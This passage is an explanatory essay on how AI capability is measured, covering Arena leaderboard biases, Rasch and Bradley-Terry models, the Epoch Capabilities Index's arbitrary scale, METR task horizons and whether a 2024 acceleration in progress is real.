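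The new votes were also biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the model the user had been chatting with. Arena estimated both biases and removed them from the ratings, but warned that scores might shift slightly as it added older votes of this kind.

Developers can also influence the pool. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, summarised a critical paper which argued that a few companies, notably Google and OpenAI, had their models drawn for far more contests than others did, and that some companies tested models on Arena in private. Arena replied that it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases, which Willison found disappointing. If a company tests 27 equally good versions and releases the one with the highest score, that score will probably still include some luck. With a margin of error of ten points, choosing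 the best of 27 adds about ten points on average, or roughly two months of progress at the average rate since GPT-4. That could easily change which model is in first place, but it would change a doubling time measured over three and a half years by only a few percent.

Arena now marks the score of any model tested anonymously before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Luck in the earlier votes does not carry over to the new ones, so the bonus should shrink as new votes accumulate.

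### New anchors and new methods

If Arena added 100 points to every rating tomorrow, the gaps and the odds would stay the same, but comparing ratings recorded before and after the change would give the wrong odds. Suppose an analyst recorded a model's rating as 1,250 last year, Arena then raised every rating by 100 points, and this year's best model has 1,400. The two recorded ratings differ by 150 points, which implies odds of 2.4 to one in the new model's favor. But the old model now has 1,350, so the real gap is 50 points and the odds are 1.3 to one. Using the recorded ratings overstates the improvement by about five sixths of a doubling of the odds.

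A change of method does more damage, because it alters the gaps between ratings, as leaving out ties does. In July 2025, Arena began to give less weight to each contest between models that meet often, so that popular pairings no longer dominate the fit. It has also removed votes by people with anomalous voting patterns, and in one clean-up it removed about 10% of votes because they came from over-repeated prompts. In July 2026, it rescored Claude Fable 5 on several boards, using only votes from the start of that month onwards. Each of these changes may have improved the ratings, but a series that crosses one of them can show a jump that doesn't come from better models. Recalculating the whole history with one method and taking every rating from the same fit, as in the table above, avoids this.

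A further problem with leaderboards that update a rating after each contest is that the rating keeps fluctuating however many games a model plays. A win adds K · (1 − p) points, where p is the predicted chance of winning, and a loss subtracts K · p. With K at 32, a correctly rated model that beats its opponent four times out of five gains 6.4 points for each win and loses 25.6 for each defeat. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, show that if a model has a fixed strength, a fit to all results at once converges on it, but these running scores do not. Running scores make sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but a released AI model usually stays the same, so fitting all the votes together suits it better.

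### Rasch and the person who is twice as able

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch arrived at the same formula in 1960 while working on school and intelligence tests. In the Rasch model from the first section, written without logarithms, a person of ability ξ answers a question of difficulty δ correctly with odds of ξ/δ. The question takes the place of the opponent, so a correct answer counts as a win for the person and a wrong one as a loss.

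Rasch used this to define what it means for one person to be twice as able as another. The abler person has the same chance of solving a problem twice as difficult as the other person has of solving the original problem. Someone of ability 6 has two-to-one odds of correctly answering a question of difficulty 3, and so does someone of ability 3 facing a question of difficulty 1.5.

A benchmark can yield a doubling claim in the same way as a leaderboard. If every question is equally hard, a model that scores 33% has odds of one to two of answering a question correctly, and a model that scores 50% has even odds. The second model is therefore twice as able in Rasch's sense, and the time between the two models is a doubling time.

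Odds calculated from a model's overall score are not proportional to its ability when questions differ in difficulty. Suppose half of a benchmark has difficulty 0.1 and half has difficulty 10. A model of ability 1 gets 91% of the easy questions and 9% of the hard ones, for a score of 50%. A model of ability 2 gets 95% and 17%, for a score of 56%. The second model's odds are twice the first's on every question, but the odds calculated from its overall score are only 1.27 times as high. To find the doubling, an analyst has to fit the statistical model to results on individual questions. Even this works only if all the questions have the same slope, because unequal slopes leave the unit of ability arbitrary.

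### Odds and ability

Lewis accepts that strengths are a ratio scale of winning odds but denies that they are a scale of ability in general. Suppose model A beats model B in 99.9% of contests on Codeforces, a competitive programming website, which gives odds of about 1,000 to one and a rating gap of 1,200 points. Lewis argues that this doesn't make A 1,000 times as good at coding. He makes the same point about a maths test on which one person gets six out of ten questions right and another gets four. Their odds of a correct answer are 3:2 and 2:3, a ratio of 2.25, but hardly anyone would say that the first person is 2.25 times as good at maths.

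The design of a contest affects how large the odds become. For example, if a player wins 60% of single games against an opponent and the games are independent, that player has higher odds of winning a match decided by who wins the most of several games.

| Games in the match | Better player wins the match | Odds | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.5 | 70 |
| 5 | 68% | 2.2 | 133 |
| 21 | 83% | 4.7 | 270 |
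| 101 | 98% | nearly 50 | about 670 |

The players are the same in every row, but longer matches reduce the effect of luck and so spread the ratings further apart. The effect of luck also varies between games. Lewis notes that the stronger player wins at tennis more reliably than the stronger team wins at football, and that luck plays a larger part in poker and backgammon than in chess.

The doubling time of a player's odds depends on the contest. When the players are fairly close, the logarithm of the odds is nearly four times as large in matches of 21 games as in single games. A player whose odds in single games double every 12 months therefore doubles her odds in such matches about every three months. Changing the contest roughly raises every strength to a power, which is the free exponent of a log-interval scale. The claim that "the odds double every year" is meaningful within one contest,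 but it is incomplete as a claim about skill at the game in general, because results from that contest cannot determine the exponent.

In 2025 Arena created a board from the 5.5% of prompts that demand the most expertise and reported that it separates models more sharply than the general board. On Arena's board for multi-turn conversations, the second- and tenth-placed models are 40 points apart, compared with 25 on the overall board, although the multi-turn board has fewer votes and noisier ratings. The slower growth in odds since November 2025 could therefore mean that models improved less, or that everyday prompts no longer separate the best ones, because a vote between two good answers to a request for a recipe reflects little more than taste.

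In some activities, being capable means being able to beat opponents. Chess players, poker professionals and litigators want to win, and a company that sells a chatbot wants users to prefer it to a rival's. The odds of winning are close to what they care about, but even in chess the odds can grow faster than ability. The best engines practically never lose to people, yet they aren't infinitely better. Most work has no opponent, and success doesn't depend on how well a competitor does. A bridge has to carry its load, and a payroll program has to pay people correctly.

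Pairwise votes also record how often one answer is better, but not by how much. Suppose one translator's text is always slightly smoother than another's, by a word or two per page, and readers always notice. She wins every comparison, so her odds are infinite. Now suppose one medical model gives the same advice as another in 90% of cases and catches a dangerous mistake the other misses in the remaining 10%. If ties count as half wins, its odds are 55 to 45, or about 1.2 to one, a lead of about 35 rating points.

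## Composite capability indices in arbitrary units

An index built from benchmark scores doesn't need the millions of votes that a leaderboard like Arena's does, because developers and researchers have already tested most models on some benchmarks, though rarely on the same ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines these scores into one number per model. GPT-4 scores 125.8, GPT-5 150, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, 167. Doubling an ECI score has no meaning because the choice of zero is arbitrary, and even the distances between scores depend on an assumed curve.

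### Joining benchmarks that few models share

A single benchmark covers a narrow range of ability. Ho and colleagues note that the first GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. Conversely, o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of everyday reasoning. Comparing models over many years therefore requires combining easy and hard benchmarks.

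The index does this with one equation:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and σ is the logistic curve. The slope α_b, also called the benchmark's discrimination, sets how steeply the score rises with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. This is the general item response model from the first section, with a whole benchmark in place of a single question.

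Suppose all slopes are 1. Model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark, and model B scores 88%. B also takes a hard benchmark, where it scores 27% and model C scores 73%. In log-odds, B is 2 units above A on the easy benchmark, and C is 2 units above B on the hard one. C is therefore 4 units above A, although A and C never took the same test. The hard benchmark is 3 units more difficult than the easy one, because B's capability is 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the hard one's.

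Real scores are noisy and the slopes are unknown, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. The fit uses no information about release dates or computing power, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

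In 2026 the index drew on 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI now fits the same equation with a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model instead of one best value.

### A zero and a unit chosen by hand

As in any item response model, shifting or stretching the capabilities changes no predicted score if the difficulties and slopes change to match. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and choose a zero point and unit by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The model has 255 parameters (179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes), so fixing these two leaves 253 to estimate.

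For the published index, Epoch AI instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150. These two scores have no margin of error because they define the scale.

One can convert the first scale to the second. Ho and colleagues put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The 0.84-unit gap between them corresponds to 20 points on the published scale, so one unit is about 24 points. Their zero, the difficulty of WinoGrande, converts to about 87. GPT-4, at 1.60, converts to 125, close to its published score.

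Converting between the scales changes the ratios between scores. GPT-5 scores 66% higher than GPT-4 on the paper's scale (2.65 against 1.60) and 19% higher on the published scale (150 against 125.8). Both scales predict the same benchmark scores, so neither percentage describes the models independently of the scale.

A doubling time calculated from the index has the same defect. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra about three and a half years later. The table applies the formula from the first section to their scores after shifting the zero, a change Epoch could have made without affecting the index's predictions.

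| Change to every score | GPT-4 | GPT-6 Astra | "Doubling time" |
|---|---|---|---|
| add 1,000 | 1,125.8 | 1,167 | 67 years |
| none | 125.8 | 167 | 8.5 years |
| subtract 100 | 25.8 | 67 | 2.5 years |
| subtract 120 | 5.8 | 47 | 14 months |
| subtract 125 | 0.8 | 42 | 7 months |

Subtracting 125.75 from the index would give a doubling time of about 131 days, which matches METR's January estimate for task horizons since 2023. This agreement is uninformative, because a suitable choice of zero can produce any doubling time.

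### Epoch's claims about points and slopes

Epoch AI in effect claims that its index is what measurement theory calls an interval scale, and does not claim that the index doubles. It describes the scale as arbitrary and absolute values as "meaningless by themselves", and warns that the two reference scores may change as new models and benchmarks arrive. In theory, it says, a jump of 10 points should be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. It also says that absolute slopes are meaningless, but that a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress.

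The best-known use of the index is a claim that its slope has changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers models released from December 2021 to December 2025 and keeps only the 17 that set a new record. Two lines that meet at a break fit these records better than a single straight line. The best-fitting break is at 8 April 2024, with a gain of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after it. The second slope is 1.85 times the first, which the article rounds to a 90% acceleration.

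An interval scale supports that ratio, so the claim is meaningful if a one-point gain near 110 represents the same increase in capability as a one-point gain near 150.

Its precision is modest even then. Epoch AI redrew the data at random many times and found 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. A broken line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch compared them using statistical criteria that penalise extra parameters. The broken line scored better in 90% of the redrawn data sets on one criterion and in about 80% on a stricter one.

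Ho and colleagues had found much the same break in their own version of the data, with the slope rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year in April 2024. Most of the underlying scores are the same, so each finding adds little independent support to the other. They also tested their procedure on artificial data with no acceleration, and it wrongly detected one in 38% of cases on average. They therefore recommend it for flagging a possible acceleration that other evidence then has to confirm.

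Epoch AI acknowledges that its 2025 analysis also did not compare the broken line with smooth exponential growth, and the two are hard to tell apart over this period. At the April 2024 break, the index stood at about 127, the score of the GPT-4 Turbo version released the next day. Epoch's line gives about 115 eighteen months earlier and about 150 eighteen months later. Subtracting 100 from these three values leaves roughly 15, 27 and 50, which grow by a factor of about 1.85 at each step. A smooth curve whose height above 100 doubles every 20 months passes through all three points without a break.

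This is not a doubling of capability, because 100 is an arbitrary zero. But a doubling time for gains is meaningful, because on an exponential path the number of points gained per year would also double every 20 months, wherever the zero is. The gain would have been about 11 points a year in April 2024 and about 30 by September 2026.

Later data fit a single step up to a faster, steady pace better than a pace that keeps doubling. Epoch AI finds that the record score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested several curves, including a hyperbolic one, on data left out of the fit. For the index and two of three other measures, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines,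 one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a one-off jump between them.

Claims of this kind now influence conclusions outside benchmark research. According to Globaia's summary, the November 2026 study in which METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled relies partly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. If the intervals are an artefact, that part of the study's evidence is an artefact too.

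### How the curve sets the intervals

The distance between two models on the index is calculated from their scores using the logistic curve, so a different curve gives different distances. The table shows three gains in score on one benchmark, each expressed as a multiple of the first.

| Gain in score | Logistic curve | Normal curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% to 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
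| 50% to 88% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 88% to 98% | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

With the logistic curve, a model that goes from 88% to 98% improves almost as much as one that goes from 50% to 88%, but with a straight line it improves about a quarter as much.

Ho and colleagues tested whether one curve fits the data better by refitting the index with a clipped straight line, which rises evenly from 0% to 100% and is flat on either side. It explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, against 86.4% for the logistic curve. The logistic curve did slightly better on another criterion, and they concluded that the two perform about equally well. In chess, the number of upsets between mismatched players can show which curve fits better, but Lewis observes that AI benchmarks are too noisy at the extremes for this test.

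He considers the choice between such curves a fairly minor problem, and that seems right. A model usually scores in the middle of the range on some of its benchmarks, where the curves nearly agree. Switching curves could change the relative size of two small upgrades, such as Gemini 3 to 3.1 and o3 to o3-pro, but would barely bend a trend over several years.

A more serious problem is that the model uses the same logistic curve for every benchmark, only shifted and stretched. This implies that, on every benchmark, going from 50% to 73% takes the same gain in capability as going from 88% to 95%. There is little reason to expect this. If half of a benchmark's questions are easy and the other half very hard, scores will rise quickly, stall near 50% while models improve a great deal, and then rise again. A logistic curve can't reproduce the stall, so part of it will appear in the fit as slow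 progress by the models.

Mokken scaling, a method from psychometrics, allows each benchmark its own curve and requires only that better models score higher. It can therefore determine the order of models' capabilities but not the distances between them. If f is a benchmark's curve and g is any increasing function, one can replace every capability C by g(C) and the curve by f(g⁻¹(·)) without changing any predicted score, because f(g⁻¹(g(C))) = f(C). The scores fit equally well whether a model's capability is C, its cube or its exponential.

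Lewis describes a related puzzle from the psychologist Joel Michell, a critic of psychological measurement. Suppose each question had an exact threshold, so that everyone above that ability answered correctly and everyone below it failed. A person who passed the ten easiest questions would then be more able than one who passed nine, but nobody could say by how much. The intervals in an item response model come from the cases in which an able person fails or a weak one succeeds. It seems odd that better questions would make those intervals impossible to measure. Lewis's possible answer is that a graded chance of success tells us more than a pass or fail, but only if the unexpected results come from ability itself and not from faults in the test.

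### No common step in the odds

Intervals between chess ratings have a fixed meaning because gaining 120 points doubles a player's odds against every opponent. The ECI would have this property if all benchmarks had the same slope, as questions do in the Rasch model, but their slopes differ. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21.

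| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Odds multiplied by, for 10 points | 2.2 | 8.2 |
| Time for the odds to double, at 15 points a year | 7 months | 2.6 months |

The odds of success on either benchmark have a true zero and a definite doubling time, but the index as a whole has no such doubling time, because the same gain in points multiplies the odds by a different factor on each benchmark. Taking the exponential of the index does not help, because with unequal slopes the result is still on a log-interval scale (see the first section).

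Lewis considers solving this by selecting benchmarks with nearly equal slopes and fitting the Rasch model to them. The exponential of a score would then have a meaningful doubling time, but he thinks such a set would be hard to assemble. The exponential would also measure only the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, which he does not equate with capability.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4 to GPT-5

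Epoch's phrase "equally impressive" can be roughly tested against people's impressions. Ho and colleagues extended their data back before 2023 and got scores of 1.01 for an early version of GPT-3, 1.62 for GPT-4 and 2.61 for GPT-5. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is about 1.6 times the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but, as they note, many people were less impressed by GPT-5 than they had been by GPT-4.

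They suggest two reasons. OpenAI released several notable models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including GPT-4o and o3, so users saw the improvement gradually, and the early scores rest on little data. Lewis proposes a third reason, that the gaps are by-products of the modelling assumptions and need not match anyone's impression.

Epoch AI's later scores support the worry about sparse data. In the fit behind its 2025 article, InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, scores 104.6, which is 21 points below GPT-4. GPT-5 is 24 points above GPT-4, so the two gaps are almost equal. But the interval for InstructGPT runs from 80 to 112. If GPT-4's score is held fixed, InstructGPT could be anywhere from 14 to 46 points below it, so that gap could be smaller or larger than the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

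Impressions are a poor standard, but the disagreement matters because few other checks exist. Lewis grants that people can often rank gaps that differ greatly in size. Most would agree that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. They struggle when the gaps are similar in size, and an acceleration of 1.85 compares gaps that differ by less than a factor of two.

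### Joining school tests

Education researchers faced the same problem long before AI. A test that suits nine-year-olds can't measure differences among fourteen-year-olds, who would answer everything correctly. To follow pupils as they grow up, test makers use a method called vertical scaling. They give neighbouring age groups some of the same questions and use these to link the results, much as Epoch links benchmarks through models that took more than one.

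The results depend on the method. Lewis reports that some methods compress the upper end of the scale, so children seem to stop improving as they go through school, while others stretch it, so their progress seems to speed up. Little evidence is available to decide between the methods, because they all start from the same answers. Small errors in the joins also accumulate. If each of five joins makes the next test's unit 10% larger than it should be, a unit at the top of the chain is about 1.6 times a unit at the bottom.

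Epoch has weaker data for the task than school test makers, who may have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils answering each one. Lewis counts about 50 benchmarks and 200 models in the ECI, with most models tested on a minority of the benchmarks. But AI models do not get tired, and researchers can retest the same model a year later, so Epoch could in principle fill the gaps.

### Thurstone's absolute zero

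An interval scale becomes a ratio scale if someone finds its zero, as physicists did for temperature. The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone tried to do this for intelligence in a 1928 article, *The Absolute Zero in Intelligence Measurement*. He had already devised a way to place children of different ages on one scale by assuming that ability follows a bell curve within each age group. On that scale, older groups had higher average scores, and the spread of scores grew almost linearly with the average.

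Thurstone extended the line backwards to the point where the spread was zero. He reasoned that if people do not differ in ability, they must have none, so he took that point as absolute zero. He found that children would be at that point around birth.

Suppose seven-year-olds have an average score of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and ten-year-olds have an average of 20 with a standard deviation of 3. The standard deviation rises by 0.1 for each unit of the average, so it would reach zero at an average of −10. Measured from −10, the two averages are 20 and 30, so the typical ten-year-old is one and a half times as able as the typical seven-year-old.

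The argument is ingenious, but it depends on the intervals it starts from. In the invented example, the spread in both groups is a tenth of the average when measured from the new zero. If we take logarithms of those scores, both groups have almost the same spread, and extending the line backwards never reaches a zero. The argument relies on the bell curve to choose between the two scales, but when the spread is only a tenth of the average, a bell curve on one scale looks very nearly like a bell curve on the other, and it would take a great many children to tell them apart. A lack of variation also doesn't always mean a lack of the thing being measured, since people have fingers but barely vary in how many.

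Thurstone's method would give an absurd answer for AI models. In Epoch AI's later scores, the models of 2023 range from 54 to 126, and those released in the first half of 2026 range from 142 to 162. The spread shrinks as the scores rise, so Thurstone's line would reach zero in the direction of stronger models instead of weaker ones. Thurstone could also take for granted that an age group is a natural population, whereas the models of a given year are whatever companies chose to release and Epoch managed to collect.

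### Rankings, robustness and prediction

There is good evidence that the index puts models in the right order, which any use of it requires. It ranks GPT-5 above o3, o3 above o1 and o1 above GPT-4o, as most users would. When Epoch AI refitted the index with extra models from before 2023, the largest change of rank was from 97th to 102nd, and at most one other model moved by more than one place. But this evidence doesn't support one scale over another, because squaring the scores would produce the same ranking.

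Evidence that the pace is stable bears more directly on the intervals. Ho and colleagues refitted the index 100 times, each time leaving out a random share of the benchmarks. The median yearly gain was 0.54 units, and 95% of the refits gave a gain between 0.43 and 0.64, compared with 0.55 when all the benchmarks were included. Changing which benchmark defines the zero and the unit made little difference to the pattern of scores. The researchers also looked for signs that developers tune their models to the benchmarks they advertise. Models scored only 0.12 units higher on those benchmarks than on others, which is less than three months of progress and could be due to chance.

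These checks test whether a few odd benchmarks drive the trend. They do not test the choice of a logistic curve, because every refit uses one. Ho and colleagues also tried the clipped straight line, but they report how well it fits, not how it would change the yearly gains. If the logistic curve distorts the scale in the same direction on most benchmarks, dropping some of them at random does not remove the distortion.

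The index also predicts benchmark scores, accounting for 81% of the variation on average in benchmarks with more than 40 results, and it closely tracks the logarithm of METR's task horizons. A single number could not do this if models' abilities were unrelated to each other. But relabelling the capability values and adjusting the curves to match would leave the predictions of benchmark scores equally accurate, so their accuracy doesn't determine the intervals between capability values either.

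Lewis reports that, across models, the index has a correlation of about 0.97 with its own ranking, so a chart of ranks over time looks much like a chart of the index. He uses this to reassure readers that the choice of curve has little effect on the overall picture. But ranks are a bad measure of pace because they depend on how often models are released. When a company has a model far better than any rival's, the top rank rises by one if it releases that model in one go, and by a hundred if it releases a hundred small improvements along the way, although the final model is the same. The ECI does not depend on release schedules in this crude way, but because the two charts look so similar, a steady-looking trend is weak evidence that ECI points are equal in size.

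It is also unclear what a single index measures. Ho and colleagues found that their fit overestimated Gemini 2.0 Flash and underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software bugs. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, the Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analyzed nearly the same data and found a second dimension, which he called "Claudiness", that combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

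The weight of each skill in the index therefore depends on which benchmarks happen to exist. Ho and colleagues give the example of splitting one benchmark into two similar halves, which makes it count almost twice even though the models and questions are the same. If most new benchmarks test coding, models that are good at coding will gain points, and a year in which developers concentrated on coding will look like a year of fast general progress. Lewis develops this into a rival explanation of the 2024 acceleration.

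### Averages of percentages

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and compares their prices, publishes an Intelligence Index that is a weighted average of scores on a chosen set of benchmarks. It doesn't rely on a model of ability, and it is much easier to understand than the ECI. It has a natural zero, since a model that gets nothing right on any of the benchmarks scores 0, and a rise from 20 to 40 is a doubling of the average score.

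The doubling applies only to that set of benchmarks and those weights. The company has to replace benchmarks as they become too easy, because models cannot score above 100%. When it moved to version 4.3 in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 61 to 53 because the new set of tests was harder or weighted differently, not because the model had become worse.

Suppose the best model of a year earlier had scored 30.5. Astra's old score of 61 would then give a doubling time of exactly one year, and its new score would give 15 months. But the 15-month figure compares scores from two versions of the index, so an analyst should use the new version for both models. If the earlier model's score also fell, from 30.5 to 20, the doubling time would be eight and a half months. A harder set of tests can lengthen or shorten the doubling time, depending on how much it lowers the scores of weak models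 relative to strong ones, and neither change reflects how fast the models improved.

The ECI handles new tests better because a harder benchmark gets a higher difficulty, which leaves the models' scores roughly where they were. Between two of Epoch's published fits, GPT-4 moved from 125.8 to 126.2, o1 from 142.3 to 142.7 and Gemini 3 Pro from 154.0 to 153.1. These shifts are small compared with a trend of 14 points a year, whereas Astra fell 8 points on the Artificial Analysis index from the change of version alone. The ECI's continuity depends on an assumed curve, and it has no true zero, whereas an average of percentages has one but loses continuity each time the tests change.

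## Comparing growth rates across different measures

On linear axes, the Epoch Capabilities Index climbs in a fairly straight line, while METR's task horizon stays close to zero for years and then shoots upwards. Lewis compares the two charts and concludes that they are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. Anyone who compares their growth rates directly can mistake a difference of scale for conflicting evidence about AI.

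### A straight line that is also an exponential

Ho and colleagues looked for a formula that converts one measure into the other. They took the models that had both an index score C and a METR horizon, fitted a line to about 60% of them chosen at random, and checked it on the rest. The result, with the horizon in minutes, was

horizon = exp(3.69 · C − 4.58)

The formula gives 3.8 minutes for GPT-4, which scores 1.60 on their scale, and three hours for GPT-5, which scores 2.65. METR's own estimates are 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and about 2.3 or 3.5 hours for GPT-5, depending on the task suite.

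Suppose the index rises by 0.55 units a year, the average pace Ho and colleagues found at the frontier. The table starts from GPT-4's score.

| Year | Index score | Gain | Horizon | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | | 3.8 minutes | |
| 1 | 2.15 | 0.55 | 29 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 2 | 2.70 | 0.55 | 3.6 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 3 | 3.25 | 0.55 | 28 hours | 24 hours |

The index gains the same amount each year, while the horizon grows by a factor of exp(3.69 × 0.55) ≈ 7.6 each year, so the horizon doubles every 12 · ln 2 / ln 7.6 ≈ 4.1 months. Ho and colleagues give four months in a footnote and "around 5" in their main text, but the formula gives about four. "AI is improving steadily" and "AI is improving exponentially" can both accurately describe this table.

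Converting the index to horizons also makes the uncertainty look larger. Ho and colleagues estimate that the index rises by 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, a modest range, but in horizons this means growing between 5-fold and 12-fold a year. Their extrapolation of the index to October 2028 corresponds to a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

The fit explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. But two series that rise over the same years will correlate whatever they measure, and METR's trend line already predicts a model's horizon fairly well from its release date alone. A stricter test would be whether models above the trend on one measure are also above it on the other.

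### Five points per doubling

On the published scale, one of Ho and colleagues' units is about 24 points, so their formula implies that the horizon doubles with every 4.5 points. Epoch AI rounds this to 5, writing that a 5-point gain "appeared to roughly correspond" to a doubling "at the time of ECI's launch". It gives the horizon as an example of something people care about that is not linear in index points.

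One way to check whether the rule still holds is to divide the index's yearly rise by the number of METR doublings per year. The index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. According to Globaia, METR's data up to April 2026 show a doubling every 129 days since 2023, or 2.8 a year, which gives 5 points per doubling. METR's January estimate of 89 days, for models released since 2024, gives 3.4 points. The result depends on the periods used to measure growth, and the periods for the index and METR's data do not match.

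Individual models give a second check. GPT-5 scores 150 on the index and has a horizon of about 3.5 hours on METR's expanded suite. The best model of the first half of 2026 scores 162. If the horizon doubles with every 5 points, that 12-point gain implies a horizon of about 18 hours. If it doubles with every 3.4 points, the implied horizon is about 40 hours. The longest horizon METR had estimated by April was roughly 17 hours, which favours 5 points per doubling. This support is weak because the model with the longest horizon may not be the one with the highest index score, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

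After that, the check no longer works. By the rule of 5, METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol (11.3, 71 and more than 270 hours) would correspond to index scores of about 158, 172 and over 181. The model can have only one score, so estimates this far apart cannot confirm or refute the rule. The rule predicts a horizon of 37 hours for GPT-6 Astra, at 167 points, and about four days of continuous work for Claude Fable 5.2, which Globaia lists at 174 in November 2026. Both predicted horizons are longer than any task in the suite that METR used through the summer.

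### Whether two series confirmed the 2024 acceleration

In Epoch AI's analysis, the index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's horizons began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. Epoch AI calls the two findings consistent. Ho and colleagues similarly compare their own 1.95-fold acceleration with a shortening of METR's doubling time from seven months to four, which is a 1.75-fold acceleration. These ratios are comparable despite the measures' different scales if the logarithm of the horizon is a straight-line function of the index, as in Ho and colleagues' formula, because a change in the slope of one is then the same proportional change in the slope of the other. Under that formula, index gains of 0.352 and 0.689 units a year convert to doubling times of 6.4 and 3.3 months.

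This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two measurements were independent, because they cover many of the same models and both lean towards programming, mathematics and reasoning. In April 2026, Epoch AI examined four measures and found an acceleration in three: the index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, and an index built from mathematics tests. Epoch warned that all three concentrate on skills where a computer can check the answers, and developers had been targeting those skills in training.

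Lewis suggests instead that the apparent speedup could come from the tests, even if the models improved at a steady rate. Each series joins older, easier tests to newer, harder ones, and he argues that the newer tests separate models more sharply. If they do, steady progress will look faster once the best models reach the new tests.

In METR's suite, which is the clearest case, the shortest tasks are single software actions and most of the others are longer projects. Suppose a project consists of 20 such actions and fails if any one fails. If a model's success rate per action rises from 90% to 95%, its odds of success on one action are multiplied by 2.1. Its success rate on the project rises from 12% to 36%, which multiplies the odds by 4. The gain in log-odds is therefore almost twice as large on the project as on the single action.

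METR fits one curve to both kinds of task, so its β is a compromise between them. Lewis notes that the models' total scores begin to climb faster at about 25%, roughly where the single actions end and the projects begin. He adds that METR's fit to the longer tasks alone gives a steeper trend. The compromise would also explain why Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell when METR changed its failures on very short tasks to successes, since one curve could then fit both kinds of task more closely.

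Lewis compared the slopes of the index's benchmarks from before and after the start of 2024. The newer ones discriminate about 1.5 times as sharply on average, and about twice as sharply without the fitting method's penalty on extreme values. Giving each benchmark its own slope should in principle account for this difference, but it cannot if the newer benchmarks also test a different mix of skills. Many 2024 benchmarks test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at, so adding them to the index raises those models' scores relative to other models.

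Two of Epoch's four measures fit this account loosely. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a low slope and no join between old and new tests, showed no acceleration. In the mathematics index, the only component from before 2024 has a slope 30% to 40% lower than the others. The bend in that index looks smaller to Lewis than the bend in the ECI, which would make sense if a smaller change in slopes produces a smaller bend. He says he may be seeing what he wants to see in that comparison, and that the evidence as a whole is far from conclusive.

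The WeirdML result has other explanations. Epoch AI points out that a model gets only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not trained for, and that only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models. With so little data, a real acceleration could easily go unnoticed.

The strongest evidence against a purely artificial acceleration comes from models that do not reason at length. Epoch AI finds that they gained 6 points a year, while the frontier of reasoning models gained 14 on the same index over roughly the same period. If the new tests simply stretched the scale, both groups should have sped up. The comparison does not rule out an effect from the index's tilt towards reasoning skills, which would favour reasoning models. Developers also put their best efforts into reasoning models after 2024, so the slower group's gains do not show how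 fast models of that kind could have improved.

There was probably a real change when reasoning models arrived, at least in the skills that the new benchmarks test. We can't tell from the two series how large it was, because the same distortion could have inflated both.

### Logarithm or power law

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that the intelligence of an AI model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. On this view, each equal gain in intelligence takes ten times as much computing power. Other people describe the same history with a power law, in which each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies capability by a constant factor. A change of scale can convert one description into the other, so they are not necessarily rival theories of how AI works.

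Ho and colleagues assume the logarithm when they estimate algorithmic progress from C = k · ln F + b. Substituting this equation, with k at 0.168, into the formula for the horizon gives

horizon = exp(3.69 · (0.168 · ln F + b) − 4.58) = constant · F^0.62

The horizon therefore follows a power law in training compute F, with an exponent of 3.69 × 0.168 ≈ 0.62 and a constant that depends on b, the quality of the algorithms. Both equations describe the same models, so ten times the compute adds 0.39 units to the index and multiplies the horizon by 10^0.62 ≈ 4.2.

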